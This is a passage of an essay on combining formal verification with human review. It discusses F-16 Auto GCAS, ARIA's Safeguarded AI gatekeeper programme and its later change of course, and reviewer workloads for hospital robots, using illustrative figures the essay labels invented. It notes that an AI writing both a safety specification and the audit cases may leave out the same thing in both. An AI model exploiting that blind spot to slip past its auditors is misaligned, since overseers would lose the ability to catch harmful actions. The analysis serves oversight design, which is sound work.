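These counts come from the system's maker and its main customer, and some of the pilots might have recovered by themselves. The FAA VAIL project's claim that F-16s have had no accidents of this kind since the system's installation can't be true of every F-16, because one flew into a forest in Michigan at night on 8 December 2020, killing its pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to his failure to recover from disorientation, with a degraded GPS signal as a contributing factor. Early F-16s had analogue flight computers that couldn't run Auto GCAS, so a fair count has to separate aircraft with the system from those without it. The crash also illustrates a difficulty for any such system, because poor navigation data can confuse the pilot and also be a reason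 for a cautious system to switch itself off.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Auto GCAS protects against one danger with one manoeuvre. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a far more ambitious attempt to combine proof with human judgement. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, designed the programme around a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes this as an AI that makes sure other AI agents stay within agreed limits, for instance when they balance an electricity grid.

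In the original plan, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives advanced AI models three jobs. Some help experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a safety specification. Others search for a proof that a proposed controller meets the specification. A training process meanwhile adapts a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify. A proof checker, itself formally verified, then accepts or rejects the proof. In words, one sample specification is

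Probability(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

Comparing an action with doing nothing prevents the AI from being blamed for every misfortune. But a care robot could then meet this specification while ignoring a patient who needed help, because she would also have come to harm if it had done nothing. A hospital would have to add a duty to help.

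Dalrymple planned for teams of people to audit the world models and review every change to a model or specification. He hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade developers worldwide to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He thought rivals might agree to this if it took less than 15 years to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI, and if the guaranteed systems meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

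The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but he now expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure.

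ARIA later also cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems such as grids and made cybersecurity the priority. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that developers might not make risky AI openly available, and events had disproved this. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can get the same AI without one. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

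In the new *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient. Ammann still hopes that people will be able to trust AI in areas that now need "human-in-the-loop oversight at every step". This is the weaker substitution claim, stated as an aim for some domains. But Ammann also writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust rests more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding software that shows auditors counterexamples, unusual cases and hidden assumptions. If this succeeds, a small team could oversee the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

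ARIA dropped the large demonstrations before anyone had run them, so the change of plan is little evidence of whether gatekeepers would work. It is better evidence of how hard it is to get everybody to use one. Under the new plan, if the same AI writes a specification and selects the unusual cases to show the auditors, it may leave the same thing out of both. Ammann partly acknowledges this weakness when she lists the reliability of AI as an open question. It would help if auditors brought their own cases.

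### Fifty hours or five hundred

Any arrangement in which a machine refers its doubtful cases to people has to limit how many it refers. Suppose a hospital group's thousand robots carry out a million actions a day. Their core refers an action to a person when it can prove neither that the rules permit it nor that they forbid it. The hospital can make the core more or less cautious by setting how certain a fact must be, such as a patient's identity, before the core may rely on it. A reviewer needs three minutes for each case:

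- If the core refers 0.1% of actions, that is 1,000 cases, or 50 hours of work a day.
- If it refers 1%, that is 10,000 cases, or 500 hours.

If each person can review cases for six hours a day, the hospital needs nine reviewers on duty each day for the first setting and 84 for the second. If it chose the second setting but kept nine reviewers, it would have 54 hours of review time for 10,000 cases, or about 19 seconds per case.

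To compare how well the two settings protect patients, suppose that 200 of the million actions would do harm. The stricter core refers 160 of them and the less strict one 120, because each core refers the most suspicious cases first. A reviewer with three minutes per case stops 80% of the harmful actions she sees, and a reviewer with 19 seconds stops 25%. All these figures are invented.

| | 0.1% referred, 9 reviewers | 1% referred, 84 reviewers | 1% referred, 9 reviewers |
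|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time for each case | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Harmful actions among them | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 96 | 128 | 40 |

With nine reviewers, the hospital protects more patients if it refers fewer cases. A manager who makes the core more cautious after an accident without hiring more reviewers may make the hospital more dangerous.

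Even the column with 84 reviewers is probably too optimistic. About one referred case in eight is harmful at the first setting, but only one in 63 at the second, and research on vigilance suggests that people who rarely find anything become less attentive. If the 84 reviewers stopped fewer than 60% of the harmful actions they saw, they would protect fewer patients than the nine do. If they still stopped 80%, they would stop 32 more harmful actions in the extra 450 hours, or one for about every 14 hours. Those hours are worth spending to prevent a death, but not to prevent a cold lunch. So the hospital should set a separate threshold for each type of action, and refer a much larger share of injections than of meals.

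It can also reduce the work by grouping similar cases. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 referrals come from 30 gaps in the rules, such as a new brand of drug that the database doesn't list. Correcting the rules takes a pharmacist 30 hours once, at an hour per gap, and the remaining 1,000 cases take 50 hours a day. Design-time oversight, which people do better, then replaces most of the daily approvals.

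No threshold catches harmful actions that the core wrongly marks as proved safe. At the 0.1% setting, 80 harmful actions a day never reach a reviewer. If staff spent ten hours a day checking 200 of the allowed actions at random, they would find a harmful one about every two months. They would learn more by investigating what the robots had done to patients who unexpectedly got worse.

### When a reviewer can help

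A hospital can pay for 50 hours of review and still get the answers too late to use. A thousand cases a day averages one every 86 seconds, but they won't arrive evenly, the reviewer needs time to decide each one, and a patient in pain can't wait behind 40 others. The robot therefore has to be able to delay an action safely until the reviewer answers. If it can't, the hospital needs either someone at the bedside or a rule that decides such cases in advance.

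The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the core's own model. Suppose the core misses one harmful action in 100, and the reviewer misses half of those she checks. If their mistakes are unrelated, one in 200 gets past both. But if she reads the same record that misled the core, she will probably make the same mistake, and the combined miss rate may stay close to one in 100. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado relied on the display that had misclassified it. For a dose of painkiller, the best independent check may be to ask the patient what she has already taken. A remote reviewer can do that by telephone, but only if her job allows more than reading a screen.

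The instructor in the F-16 case could see the dive for himself from his own aircraft. He could order the student to recover, but he couldn't take control of the student's aircraft. Authority to stop a machine is of little use without the means to do it, and those means have to work when the people who would normally respond can't.

Finally, reviewers must be able to stop the machine without harming their position at work. If a nurse thinks there is a 2% chance that a dose is dangerous, and checking it would delay it by only ten minutes, she should stop the robot and check. But the dose will be fine 49 times out of 50, and if her manager counts those stops as errors, she will soon learn to let doubtful doses through. The hospital should instead judge whether her doubt was reasonable when she stopped the robot. It should also review doses she approved too quickly, because nobody complains about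 a hasty approval that happens to do no harm.

### Who should overrule whom?

The core should overrule a person when there is no time to discuss the decision and its fallback action does little harm. An unnecessary pull-up takes a few seconds out of an F-16 pilot's training flight, while a missed one kills him. Aviation authorities made a similar choice for mid-air collisions after the accident at Überlingen.

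The core should also block obvious slips. If a nurse means to order 6.0 milligrams of a drug and types 60, the core should reject the order, because nobody intended that dose and she can correct it in seconds. It should also refuse when one person alone orders something irreversible, such as deleting every copy of a patient's records. A caller who pretends to be the medical director may persuade a tired technician, but the core can still require a second authorised person.

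A person should be able to stop an action that the core allows, if stopping is safe. For example, a nurse who sees an open packet of tablets in the patient's handbag knows something that wasn't in the proof, and a false alarm causes only a short delay. European law will also require this power for many high-risk systems.

When the core has a fact wrong, correcting the fact is better than overriding the verdict. If a suitcase on the bed has added 20 kilograms to the patient's weight, the nurse should remove it and have the core recalculate. She is the better judge of what is on the bed, and the core will still flag an allergy she has forgotten.

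The hardest case is a core that blocks urgent treatment. How easily a doctor can override the block should depend on the reason for it. If the core has only failed to find a proof that the treatment is permissible, the rules may not cover the situation. A doctor at the bedside should then be able to go ahead and record her reasons, because her patient may die before anyone writes the missing rule. If the core has proved that the rules forbid the treatment, the people who wrote them probably considered cases like this, and they had more time to think than she does. She may still be right to treat, but she should need a second doctor's agreement.

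Even an order to stop sometimes needs a check. A visitor distressed by a ventilator's noise, or a nurse who mistakes the ventilator for another machine, may press the off switch. The core should keep the ventilator running until someone confirms that a colleague is ventilating the patient with a hand-operated bag.
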